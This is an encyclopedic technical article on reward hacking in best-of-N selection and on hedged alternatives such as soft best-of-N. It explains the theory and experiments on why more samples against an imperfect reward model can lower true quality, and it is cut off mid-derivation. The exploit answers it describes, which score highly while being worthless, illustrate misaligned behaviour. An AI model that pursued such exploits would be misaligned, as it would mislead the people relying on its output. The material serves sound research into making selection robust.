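# Hedged selection and conservative decoding against reward hacking at inference time, and when their guarantees hold

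## Choosing the best of several answers with an imperfect reward model

Hedged selection and conservative decoding are methods for choosing among several answers from a language model when the score that guides the choice is unreliable. A language model generates text at random, so submitting the same prompt twice usually produces two different answers, and one may be much better than the other. Developers use this variation at inference time, when the trained model answers prompts and its weights no longer change, by drawing several answers, scoring each automatically, and returning the one with the highest score. This often improves quality a good deal. But automatic scores contain errors, and with enough answers, one will eventually get a high score by mistake. Hedged and conservative methods still search through several answers but rely less on the top score.

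The score usually comes from a reward model, a language model with an extra output that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Annotators mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training adjusts the model so that its scores predict those choices. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))). An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

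### The algorithm and the reasons for using it

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here the actions are answers, and the base policy (π_ref) is the language model before any selection. Best-of-N sampling, in the form that Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse, takes a prompt and a number N and has three steps:

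1. Draw N answers independently from the base policy.
2. Compute the reward model's score for each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

N is the only setting. At N = 1 the procedure is the base policy itself, and a larger N means harder selection.

The main advantage of best-of-N sampling is that it doesn't require retraining the language model. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, point out that training-based methods must repeat their most compute-intensive step whenever preferences change, whereas best-of-N needs only a new reward model. The N samples are independent, so they can be generated in parallel. However, generation takes N times as much compute, and *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) mentions several attempts to train a model that reproduces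 the best-of-N distribution from a single sample. The extra compute can be worthwhile for hard questions. In *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, using the compute equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Anthropic did not offer this method in the product it released at the time.

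The proxy reward (r̂) is the score the selector can compute. The true reward (r*) is the quality the proxy stands in for, such as the correctness of a proof or the helpfulness of a reply. Reward hacking occurs when selection keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward falls. In this setting the language model's weights stay fixed and the harm comes entirely from the selection, so the term does not imply a scheming model. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. The hacking threshold is their term for the selection strength beyond which true reward falls.

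### A worked example

Suppose the base policy produces three kinds of answer to a prompt. One kind, the exploits, might be confident replies that cite an invented reference and get a very high score from the reward model.

| Kind of answer | Share of the base policy's answers | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 0.1% | 1 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 89.9% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

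The reward model is exactly right about 999 answers in every 1,000, which is far better than any real one.

Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever the sample contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N. It returns a mediocre answer only if all N are mediocre, with probability 0.899^N. In the remaining cases, with probability 0.999^N − 0.899^N, it returns a good answer. Weighting the true rewards by these probabilities gives

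expected true reward = 0.9·(0.999^N − 0.899^N) + 0.5·0.899^N = 0.9·0.999^N − 0.4·0.899^N.

| N | Chance of returning an exploit | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 37 | 3.6% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.96 | 0.33 |

True reward peaks at N = 37, the hacking threshold of this example. With probability 0.1·0.899^N, one more sample is a good answer that replaces a mediocre one, for a gain of 0.4. With probability 0.001, it is an exploit, and the true reward of the current choice is lost. The first probability shrinks quickly as N grows, since the first N samples almost certainly include a good answer already, while the second stays constant. Beyond N = 37, the expected loss from another sample exceeds the expected gain. From N = 512 onwards, best-of-N does worse than a single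 random answer, but the decline can't be detected from the proxy reward, which keeps rising with N.

### Distance, regret, coverage and error

The conservative methods limit how far selection may move from the base policy, so they need a measure of distance. All the measures are based on the probability ratio, which is how many times more likely an answer is under the selection method than under the base policy. At N = 100, the ratio in the example is about 95 for each exploit and about 9 for each good answer.

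The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the natural logarithm of the probability ratio, averaged over the answers that the new method returns. A policy that returned only good answers would have a ratio of 10 on each of them and a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. A policy that returned only exploits would have a ratio of 1,000 and a KL divergence of about 6.9.

The chi-squared divergence is half the base policy's average of (probability ratio − 1)². It is 4.5 for the policy that returns only good answers and 499.5 for the one that returns only exploits. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore triples the KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by 111. Best-of-100 has almost the same KL divergence (2.4) as the policy that returns only good answers, but its chi-squared divergence is 8.1, because exploits dominate the average of squares even though they make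 up only one in ten returned answers.

Regret is the expected true reward of a comparison policy, chosen by the analyst, minus that of the method being evaluated. A bound on regret therefore guarantees little if the comparison policy is weak. Against a comparison policy that returns only good answers, the regret is 0.36 for the base policy, 0.04 for best-of-37 and 0.57 for best-of-1,000.

Coverage (C) is the comparison policy's average probability ratio to the base policy. Here C is 10 because the base policy produces a good answer one time in ten; if it did so one time in 1,000, C would be 1,000. Despite the name, a small C means that the base policy covers the good answers well. The comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy is (C − 1)/2, so either quantity can be calculated from the other.

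Reward-model error (ε) is the root mean squared gap between proxy and true reward over the base policy's answers to one prompt. In the example, the gap is 1 on a thousandth of the answers and 0 elsewhere, so ε = √0.001, or about 0.03. Over the answers that best-of-1,000 returns, however, the root mean squared gap is 0.80. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this difference, because a developer can estimate the first number from ordinary samples, but the user experiences the second. Huang and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of ε, which measures how large the errors are, and C, which measures how far selection has to move from the base policy to reach good answers.

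### Measuring the effect with a gold reward model

In the example, the true rewards are known by construction. For a real language model, plotting true reward against N requires quality judgments on thousands of answers per prompt, and human annotators are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators, and most later experiments have done the same.

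Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The base policy generated pairs of answers, and the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, which gave them 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then ran best-of-N against each proxy and scored the chosen answers with the gold model. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

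They plotted the curve against KL divergence, which for best-of-N they computed as ln N − (N − 1)/N. (The formula assumes that no two answers tie. In the worked example most answers tie, which is why best-of-100 has a KL divergence of 2.4 there and not 3.6.) With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for two fitted constants, the gain in gold reward over the base policy followed

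gain = d·(a − b·d).

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the gain falls slowly as N increases. A curve that peaked at N = 100 would lose its whole gain only at several million samples. The gain falls much faster in the worked example because the highest-scoring answers there are worthless. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a run up to N = 60,000.

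Larger proxies had a smaller b and gave better gold scores. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies hardly beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter base policy gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

Reinforcement learning against the same proxies took far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve gold reward and to damage it, so a given KL divergence does not mean the same amount of optimisation across methods. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to reinforcement learning, it worked like stopping early, in that the gold reward at a given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings, but it is still a reason not to assume that keeping KL divergence from the base policy low will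 improve the trade-off by itself.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that using a gold reward model in place of human judgment is a weakness, because the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people really want. They also suspected that reward models correlate with one another. If the proxy and the gold model share a mistake, the experiment misses it, so the measured damage may be too small.

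In later experiments, Khalaf and colleagues used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold model, with proxies of only 44 million parameters and 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to simulate disagreement among annotators. True reward rose and then fell with N in some runs, while in others it fell from the start, so it was best not to select at all. With that much label noise, true reward can start to fall at ordinary values of N. Ichihara and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which, with 25% noise, best-of-N got worse beyond N = 16.

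*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports the largest recent version, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and N up to 8,192. The best gold reward a proxy could deliver at its optimal N grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of preference comparisons. That square root is only about 40% larger for the largest dataset (300,000 comparisons) than for the smallest (600). The exact form is uncertain, because log M fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. More preference data therefore moves the threshold outwards, but slowly.

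It is less clear how often the fall occurs outside such constructed settings. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked at tasks where a program can check the answer, which removes the need for a gold model. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, they found few failures among the top-scoring answers, and all of those failures were in code generation. But their pools held 32 answers per prompt, and they stress that a pool of a given size cannot rule out a decline at larger N. In the worked example, best-of-32 is still on the rising part of the curve. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a larger N also increasingly favours candidates with over-optimistic scores in models that control robots.

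The simplest remedy is a smaller N, but a developer who does not know the true rewards cannot tell that 37 is the best value, and a small N also gives fewer chances to find a good answer. The alternatives allow a large N but change how the answer is selected. A developer can draw an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores, instead of always taking the top one. The developer can also keep the selection close to the base policy by penalising or capping large probability ratios, or lower a score before choosing if there are signs that it is unreliable. Finally, the developer can combine several reward models or several generators, so that exploiting one of them is not enough for an answer to be chosen.

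## Why more samples can make the chosen answer worse

Suppose an answer's score is its true reward plus a random error, and the errors average zero over everything the base policy writes. Among the answers that best-of-N returns, the errors are positive on average, because a large positive error helps an answer win. This effect is called the winner's curse. If 100 answers are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution, the winner's score exceeds its true reward by 2.5 standard deviations on average.

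Overestimation alone does not make the chosen answer worse, however. Suppose an answer's score is its true reward plus an error, and the two are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An answer with score s then has an expected true reward of s/2, and the other half of its score is, on average, error. Best-of-100 returns answers with an average score of 3.5 and an average true reward of 1.8. For best-of-1,000 the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. Both the overestimate and the true reward grow with N. For true reward to fall, the answers with the highest scores must have lower true reward on average than answers with slightly lower scores.

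### The calibration curve near the top scores

The calibration curve is the average true reward of answers as a function of their proxy score. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the score can be replaced by its percentile u among the base policy's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The winner lies below u only if all N answers do, which has probability u^N. The winner's percentile therefore has density N·u^(N−1), and

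expected true reward at N = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du,

where Q(u) is the average true reward of answers at percentile u. Khalaf and colleagues used this representation, and Gui and colleagues built their analysis on it. Anyone who knows Q can calculate the result for every N. As N grows, the formula puts nearly all its weight on the top of the curve. At N = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores with probability 47%, although that 1% hardly affects an average over all answers. Benchmarks that grade reward models by average accuracy can therefore miss the errors that matter most for best-of-N.

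In the running example, the curve equals 0.5 up to the 89.9th percentile, 0.9 from there to the 99.9th, and 0 above that. Putting these values into the integral gives the formula from the worked example.

The value of one more sample also has a simple form. A new answer changes the result only if it beats the current best. For a given percentile u, the current best lies below u and the new answer above it with probability u^N·(1 − u). The expected gain from sample N + 1 is the sum of all the rises and falls in the curve, each multiplied by this probability. The running example has one rise of 0.4 and one fall of 0.9, so the gain is

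0.4·0.101·0.899^N − 0.9·0.001·0.999^N.

It turns negative at N = 37, the hacking threshold found earlier. The probability u^N·(1 − u) is greatest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of the hundredth sample depends mostly on the curve's shape near the 99th percentile.

If the curve is flat at the top, more samples eventually stop helping but do no harm. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a limit of this kind in code generation, where a model is resampled until a program passes its unit tests. Some wrong programs also pass, and these false positives cap the gains from resampling. Suppose a share p of programs are correct and all of these pass, while a share f of the wrong ones also pass. Unlimited resampling then returns a correct program with probability p/(p + (1 − p)·f). With f = 5%, the cap is 90% for a model that is right 30% of the time, but only 51%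 for one that is right 5% of the time. Accuracy rises to the cap and stays there because all passing programs share the top score.

### How many peaks true reward can have

Khalaf and colleagues asked what shapes the curve of true reward against selection strength can take. Their Theorem 1 covers selection methods with a single strength setting, such as N in best-of-N, under two assumptions:

1. Raising the setting shifts probability towards higher scores, in the sense that the ratio of the new density to the old one increases with the score. (The technical name is strict total positivity of order 2.)
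2. The derivative of the log density with respect to the setting is continuous and strictly increasing in the score.

Best-of-N satisfies both conditions. Its log density at percentile u is ln N + (N − 1)·ln u, whose derivative with respect to N, 1/N + ln u, increases with u. By the theorem, if the true reward is bounded and non-negative, its expected value either moves in one direction as N grows or has exactly one turning point.

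That leaves four regimes, in which true reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. Khalaf and colleagues use "reward hacking" only for the second and call the third "reward grokking". Their title for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, because true reward is still rising at the largest N in two of the four regimes. Which regime applies depends on how true reward varies with the score, which the theorem does not restrict.

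The absence of any such restriction causes a second problem, because the conclusion is false for some true rewards. Let true reward be 1 for answers between the 80th and 95th percentiles of the proxy score and for answers above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. This might describe a reward model that overrates padded answers but reserves its very highest scores for excellent ones. The integral gives

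expected true reward = 0.95^N − 0.8^N + 1 − 0.999^N.

| N | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.50 |
| 78 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 |

The true reward is bounded and non-negative, and best-of-N meets both assumptions, yet the chosen answer's true reward has two turning points as N grows, a peak at N = 9 and a low near N = 78. Slightly smoothing the sudden jumps in true reward would barely change these figures, so the jumps don't explain the turning points. A developer who tested values of N up to 100 would conclude that 9 was best and miss the far better results at N = 5,000.

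Gui and colleagues prove that expected true reward under best-of-N, as a function of N, has no more turning points than the calibration curve. In the counterexample, the curve rises, falls and rises again, and best-of-N reproduces both turning points. If the curve rises and then falls once, expected true reward has at most one peak. In the running example, the gain from another sample contains a positive term proportional to 0.899^N and a negative term proportional to 0.999^N. The positive term shrinks faster because the rise lies at a lower percentile than the fall, so once another sample stops helping, it never helps again.

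Under this condition, a developer can stop increasing N once the estimated gain from another sample is no longer positive. HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning procedure, also relies on there being a single best setting. The condition can fail for an average over many prompts even if it holds for each of them. For example, Gui and colleagues describe easy prompts that peak early and hard prompts that peak late, whose combined curve can have several turning points.

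### Which errors bend the curve downwards

Gui and colleagues then ask what kind of error makes the top of the curve turn down. They start with scores that equal a bounded true reward plus an independent error. An extremely high score could come from a high true reward or from a large error, and the shape of the error distribution determines which is more likely.

With normally distributed errors, each additional unit of error reduces the density by a larger factor than the last. A very high score is therefore much better explained by a high true reward than by a low one, and the calibration curve climbs towards the highest possible true reward. With Laplace errors, the density falls by the same factor for every unit, so a high true reward keeps a fixed advantage and the curve levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those of Student's t distribution, an error of 101 is almost as likely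 as one of 100. A very high score then carries almost no information about true reward, and the curve falls back to the base policy's average.

The mathematics rests on one number. Let p(t) be the density of the error at t, and let λ* be the limit of −(d/dt) ln p(t) as t grows. (This λ* describes the errors and has nothing to do with the inverse temperature λ of soft best-of-N.) The top of the calibration curve approaches

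E[R·exp(λ*·R)] / E[exp(λ*·R)],

where R is the true reward of a random answer from the base policy. For normal errors λ* is infinite and the expression becomes the highest possible reward. For Student's t errors λ* is 0 and it becomes the ordinary average. Laplace errors with scale b have λ* = 1/b. If half of all answers are correct and b = 1, best-of-N approaches an accuracy of 73% and never gets beyond it.

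When the errors are heavy-tailed and best-of-N beats a random answer at some N, there must be a best finite N, and it can be quite small. For a task in which half the answers are correct, Gui and colleagues calculated that the best N is 5 for Student's t errors with 1 degree of freedom, 11 with 3 degrees, and between 22 and 24 with 5 degrees (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). Tripling the size of the errors barely changed these values and mainly lowered performance at the best N.

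Best-of-N provably never declines when errors are independent and the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for normal and Laplace errors. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that errors are normal but that scores of bad answers vary more than scores of good ones. At extreme scores, the spread of the errors matters more than the average score, so the highest-scoring answers tend to come from whichever level of true reward has the most variable scores. If that is the lowest level, best-of-N ends up returning the worst answers. Gui and colleagues ran six simulations with errors of this kind and found a clear decline in four. The largest drop was 1.94 on a true-reward scale about 3.5 wide, which took best-of-N below random selection. In one failing case the reward model still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time, so good average ranking does not rule out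 a decline.

The N at which true reward starts to fall depends on how high in the score distribution the defect lies. If two calibration curves differ only in the top share δ of scores, their expected true rewards at N differ by at most the range of true reward times 1 − (1 − δ)^N. In the running example, the exploits occupy the top 0.1% of scores. If they had been good answers with a true reward of 0.9, best-of-32 would have improved by less than 0.03 and best-of-1,000 by 0.57. Gui and colleagues use a similar argument to warn that testing up to a given N cannot rule out a later fall. A small enough heavy-tailed component barely changes the results in the tested range but still eventually pulls true reward back to the average.

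The main simulations combined nine error models with six levels of correlation between score and true reward, with N up to 512. In 24 of the 54 combinations, true reward clearly rose and then fell as N increased. All 24 had Student's t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, true reward was still rising at N = 512. The theory predicts that it eventually falls back to the average in this case too, but too slowly for the simulations to show it.

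### Competition between correct and incorrect answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies problems with a definite right answer. On these problems, best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer in the sample scores above the highest-scoring incorrect one. If a share p of answers are correct, a sample of N contains about N·p correct and N·(1 − p) incorrect answers.

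Going from one sample to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At very large N, the chosen answer comes from whichever group, correct or incorrect, has the heavier upper tail of scores. Together, these two conditions give the four regimes that Khalaf and colleagues describe.

| Accuracy as N grows | A correct answer usually outscores an incorrect one | Heavier upper tail |
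|---|---|---|
| Steady gain | Yes | Correct answers |
| Rise, then fall | Yes | Incorrect answers |
| Fall, then rise | No | Correct answers |
| Steady loss | No | Incorrect answers |

These conditions cover only the first step and the limit, so for unusual score distributions accuracy could still change direction several times in between. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, accuracy changes direction at most once. The logarithm of the ratio of two normal densities is a quadratic function of the score, so the calibration curve has at most one turning point, and by the theorem of Gui and colleagues, so does accuracy.

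In the normal case, write μ_c and σ_c for the mean and standard deviation of correct answers' scores, and μ_w and σ_w for those of incorrect (wrong) answers. Accuracy rises and then falls when μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. Correct answers score higher on average, which helps at small N, but incorrect answers vary more, which matters at large N. The highest of N normal scores lies roughly √(2·ln N) standard deviations above the mean. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate crossover point

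N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2·(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

N* is the number of samples at which the best incorrect score catches up with the best correct one, which may not be exactly the N with the highest accuracy. The formula is very sensitive to its inputs. Yano and colleagues report score statistics for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on answers by Meta's language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, correct answers have a mean score of 6.4 and a variance of 2.2, while incorrect answers have a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 7.5, so N* is about 125. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the means are 8.3 and 4.7 and the variances 7.1 and 12, so N* is about 25,000. These are rough calculations from rounded, dataset-wide figures, but they suggest that choosing among 1,000 samples with the same reward model can be safe on one task and harmful on another.

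Even when imperfect selection works, its failure rate falls slowly as the number of samples N grows. With a perfect selector, the failure rate falls exponentially, roughly as exp(−N·p), where p is the chance that a sampled answer is correct, because one correct answer in the sample is enough. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect selector and normally distributed scores, it falls only as a power of N, even if the standard deviation of scores is larger for correct answers (σ_c) than for incorrect ones (σ_w). Apart from slowly varying factors, the failure rate falls as N^(−k), where k = (σ_c/σ_w)² − 1. If σ_c is 20% larger than σ_w, k is 0.44.

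### How often true reward falls with real reward models

Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model. For each combination, they compared the average accuracy of the four highest-scoring of the 32 answers to each prompt with that of all 32. The top four were less accurate than average in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks. In four of the six, the accuracy of the chosen answer clearly fell as the number of samples, N, grew. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, it peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With the other three, it fell from the start, by between 7.6 and 17.1 points, and the remedy for such a steady loss is not to select at all.

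The diagnostic can also be used to set a limit on N. If the top four looked worse than average on half of the data, Gui and colleagues used that half to choose a limit and checked it on the other half. Over the six problem cases, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points compared with best-of-32. A version of soft best-of-N that uses ranks instead of raw scores gained the same amount. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted which cases needed a limit about as well, so the top of the curve added little to the prediction in practice. The method also needs answers with known true rewards.

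In a smaller experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems, and several reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy as N increased. When one of them, Tulu-3 8B, was given only the answer, its best N fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy dropped by 6 points between N = 4 and N = 256. Its top-scoring 1% of answers went from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate. Replacing the question with a placeholder, while keeping the usual chat format, did not produce a clear decline. The change of format may therefore have caused the failure, and a reward model that is safe in one format may not be safe in another.

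Yano and colleagues studied much larger samples, using 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming, and six leading reward models scored the answers. Correct answers had a higher mean score than incorrect ones in 89% of cases. In 71% of cases, they had a higher mean but a lower variance. If scores are normally distributed, this combination makes the accuracy of the chosen answer rise and then fall as more answers are sampled.

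This 71% can be consistent with the few failures that Gui and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different things. Yano and colleagues' condition applies to the limit of very large N, and N* may be far larger than any realistic number of samples. The condition also assumes normal distributions, which often fit poorly. For the smallest Skywork reward model, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the correct-answer distributions and 23% of the incorrect-answer ones. A poor fit matters most in the extreme tail. Gui and colleagues averaged over all the prompts in a task, which can hide prompts on which accuracy falls.

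Yano and colleagues found that overall accuracy can rise with more samples while accuracy falls on the problems where reward hacking occurs. With the smallest Skywork reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% at N = 32 to 37.3% at N = 8,192. On the problems with reward hacking, it rose from 15.8% to a peak of 16.3% at N = 256, then fell to 3.7%. Three other reward models showed the same pattern, though the fall was smaller for one of them. A fall on these problems is unsurprising because they were chosen for showing hacking, but a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

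Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early without knowing the correct answers. It fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores of the answers so far, treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers, and stops once the number of samples exceeds the estimated N*, with a minimum of 32. With the smallest Skywork model and a budget of 8,192, the rule used 28% fewer samples and left overall accuracy unchanged at 37.3%. On the problems with hacking, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 7.9%, still well below the peak. The rule can stop too soon if incorrect answers have the higher mean and correct answers have the larger variance, but this occurred in only 1.4% of cases.

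### Guarantees based on the average error

A developer rarely knows the calibration curve at the 99.9th percentile. Huang and colleagues avoid the need for it by working only with the coverage C and the reward-model error ε. Their Theorem 3.1 applies when proxy and true rewards both lie between 0 and R_max, ε is at most 1, and N is at least a constant times C·ln(R_max/ε). Up to another constant, the regret of best-of-N is then at most

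R_max·C·ln(R_max/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as one from the comparison policy. The second term is the loss that can come from trusting the scores. Best-of-N can return an answer only if it appears in the sample, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as under the base policy. The average squared error over returned answers is therefore at most N·ε², and the average error is at most √(N·ε²). In the running example ε² is 0.001, so this term reaches 1 at N = 1,000. True reward never exceeds 0.9 there, so beyond that point the bound gives no useful guarantee.

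The best N balances the two terms. If we leave out constants and the logarithm and set R_max = 1, C/N equals ε·√N when N = (C/ε)^(2/3), and each term is then C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). For the running example, with C = 10 and ε = 0.032, this gives N = 46, close to the true optimum of 37. The agreement is partly luck, because keeping the logarithm would give 106. At N = 46 each term is 0.22, while the actual regret at N = 37 is 0.04. The theorem is useful for understanding how regret scales with C and ε, but much less useful for choosing N in a particular case.

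Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any C of 16 or more, every method that works by sampling answers and scoring them has a regret of at least ¼·√(C·ε²) on some problem with error ε and coverage of at most C. No such method can therefore guarantee a regret that shrinks faster than in proportion to ε. The rate ε^(2/3) is slower than this limit, because halving the regret requires reducing the reward model's error by a factor of 2.8 rather than 2.

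Theorem 3.2 shows that the gap comes from best-of-N itself, not from a loose proof. For any N above a constant and any ε up to 1/4, there is a problem with good coverage on which the regret of best-of-N is at least of order √(N·ε²), up to logarithmic factors. For every N, there is also a problem on which its regret is at least of order ε^(2/3). The difficult problem may differ for each N, so the theorem leaves open the possibility that some value of N does very well on a given prompt. It does exclude a rule that picks N from C and ε alone and always achieves the better rate. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that N has to be large to find good answers and small to avoid exploits.

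Best-of-N does better under a stronger condition. Ordinary coverage is an average of the probability ratio between the comparison policy and the base policy, whereas uniform coverage, C∞, is its maximum over all answers. By Theorem 3.4, if N is at least C∞, the regret is at most of order

R_max·exp(−N/C∞) + √(N·ε²).

The first term now falls exponentially, so N can stay small. At N of about C∞·ln(R_max/ε), the regret is of order √(C∞·ε²·ln(R_max/ε)), which is proportional to ε apart from the logarithm. The running example satisfies this condition well, because a policy that returns only good answers has a ratio of 10 on each, so C∞ and C are both 10. The recommended N is 10·ln(1/0.032), or about 35. This time the closeness to 37 is not a coincidence, because exp(−N/10) is almost the same as 0.899^N, the term in the exact formula for the probability that none of the N samples is a good answer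 or an exploit.

C∞ can be far larger than C. Suppose a comparison policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy, but 1% of the time it returns answers that the base policy produces once in 100,000 attempts. The ratio on those answers is 1,000, so C∞ is 1,000, while C is about 11. Huang and colleagues expect such a gap to be normal for language models, whose probabilities are exponentials of internal scores and can differ enormously between answers.

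All these bounds depend on the average size of the reward model's errors, not on where they occur. Suppose the exploits in the running example were replaced by excellent answers with a true reward of 1 that the reward model wrongly scored 0. The error would again be 1 on a thousandth of the answers, so ε would be the same. But best-of-N would hardly ever return one of these answers at large N, and true reward would rise steadily towards 0.9. Huang and colleagues note that ε may not be the tightest measure of reward error and that their bounds may therefore be conservative.

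## Sampling by score instead of taking the top score

In best-of-N, an answer that scores 1 always beats one that scores 0.9, even if the reward model is often wrong by more than 0.1. If the developer instead samples an answer with a probability that rises with its score, the higher-scoring answer is only slightly more likely to be chosen.

### The exponentially tilted distribution

Suppose a developer wants a policy π with a high average proxy reward that stays close to the base policy. One way to express this is to maximise

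E_π[r̂] − (1/λ)·KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π[r̂] is the average proxy reward of answers drawn from π. Each unit of KL divergence costs 1/λ units of proxy reward, so 1/λ is the regularisation strength β. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually has the same objective, but it pursues it by retraining the model.

The solution is the exponentially tilted distribution,

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(λ·r̂(y)) / Z,

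where Z is the average of exp(λ·r̂) over the base policy's answers and makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check that it is optimal, insert π_λ into the definition of KL divergence, which gives

KL(π‖π_λ) = KL(π‖π_ref) − λ·E_π[r̂] + ln Z.

The objective therefore equals (ln Z − KL(π‖π_λ))/λ. Z does not depend on π, and KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_λ is the unique maximiser. Therefore, no policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy as π_λ has a higher average proxy reward, but this does not establish anything about true reward.

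A language model can't sample from π_λ directly because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it would have to multiply the usual probability of each possible token by the average of exp(λ·r̂) over all the ways the answer could continue. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are about 10^470 continuations. If tokens were independent and the score were an average of separate token scores, this problem would disappear because each token's probability could be adjusted separately. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case but stresses that real language models do not satisfy it.

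A developer can sample exactly from the tilted distribution π_λ if no score can exceed a known limit R_max. The developer draws answers one by one, accepts each with probability exp(λ·(r̂ − R_max)), and returns the first accepted answer. Khalaf and colleagues' description of tilted distributions as "impossible to realize in practice" is therefore slightly too strong. However, exact sampling is practical only when the limit is tight, because it takes exp(λ·R_max)/Z draws on average. In the running example at λ = 15, the average is 42 draws, but it would be about 137 million if the developer knew only that scores never exceed 2.

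### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N approximates the tilted distribution with a fixed number of samples. It draws and scores N answers as best-of-N does, but returns answer i with probability exp(λ·r̂_i) divided by the sum of exp(λ·r̂_j) over all N answers.

At λ = 0 this is the base policy, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-N. (Mayrink Verdun and colleagues write λ for the reciprocal of this quantity.)

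Soft best-of-N is less likely to return an exploit when the sample contains many good answers. At λ = 15, an exploit in the running example has about 4.5 times the weight of a good answer (e^1.5). If a sample of 10 contains one exploit, one good answer and eight mediocre ones, soft best-of-N returns the exploit 81% of the time. If a sample of 1,000 contains one exploit, 100 good answers and 899 mediocre ones, it returns the exploit only 4% of the time. Ordinary best-of-N returns the exploit in both cases. A larger sample can therefore make soft selection safer, provided that good answers are common enough to outweigh the exploits.

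For a given answer, the probability under soft best-of-N is π_ref(y)·exp(λ·r̂(y)) times the expected value of 1/(average weight in a sample that contains y). As N grows, the average weight settles at Z and the formula turns into π_λ. Mayrink Verdun and colleagues bound the remaining difference by

KL(π_λ‖π_N,λ) ≤ ln(1 + V/N),

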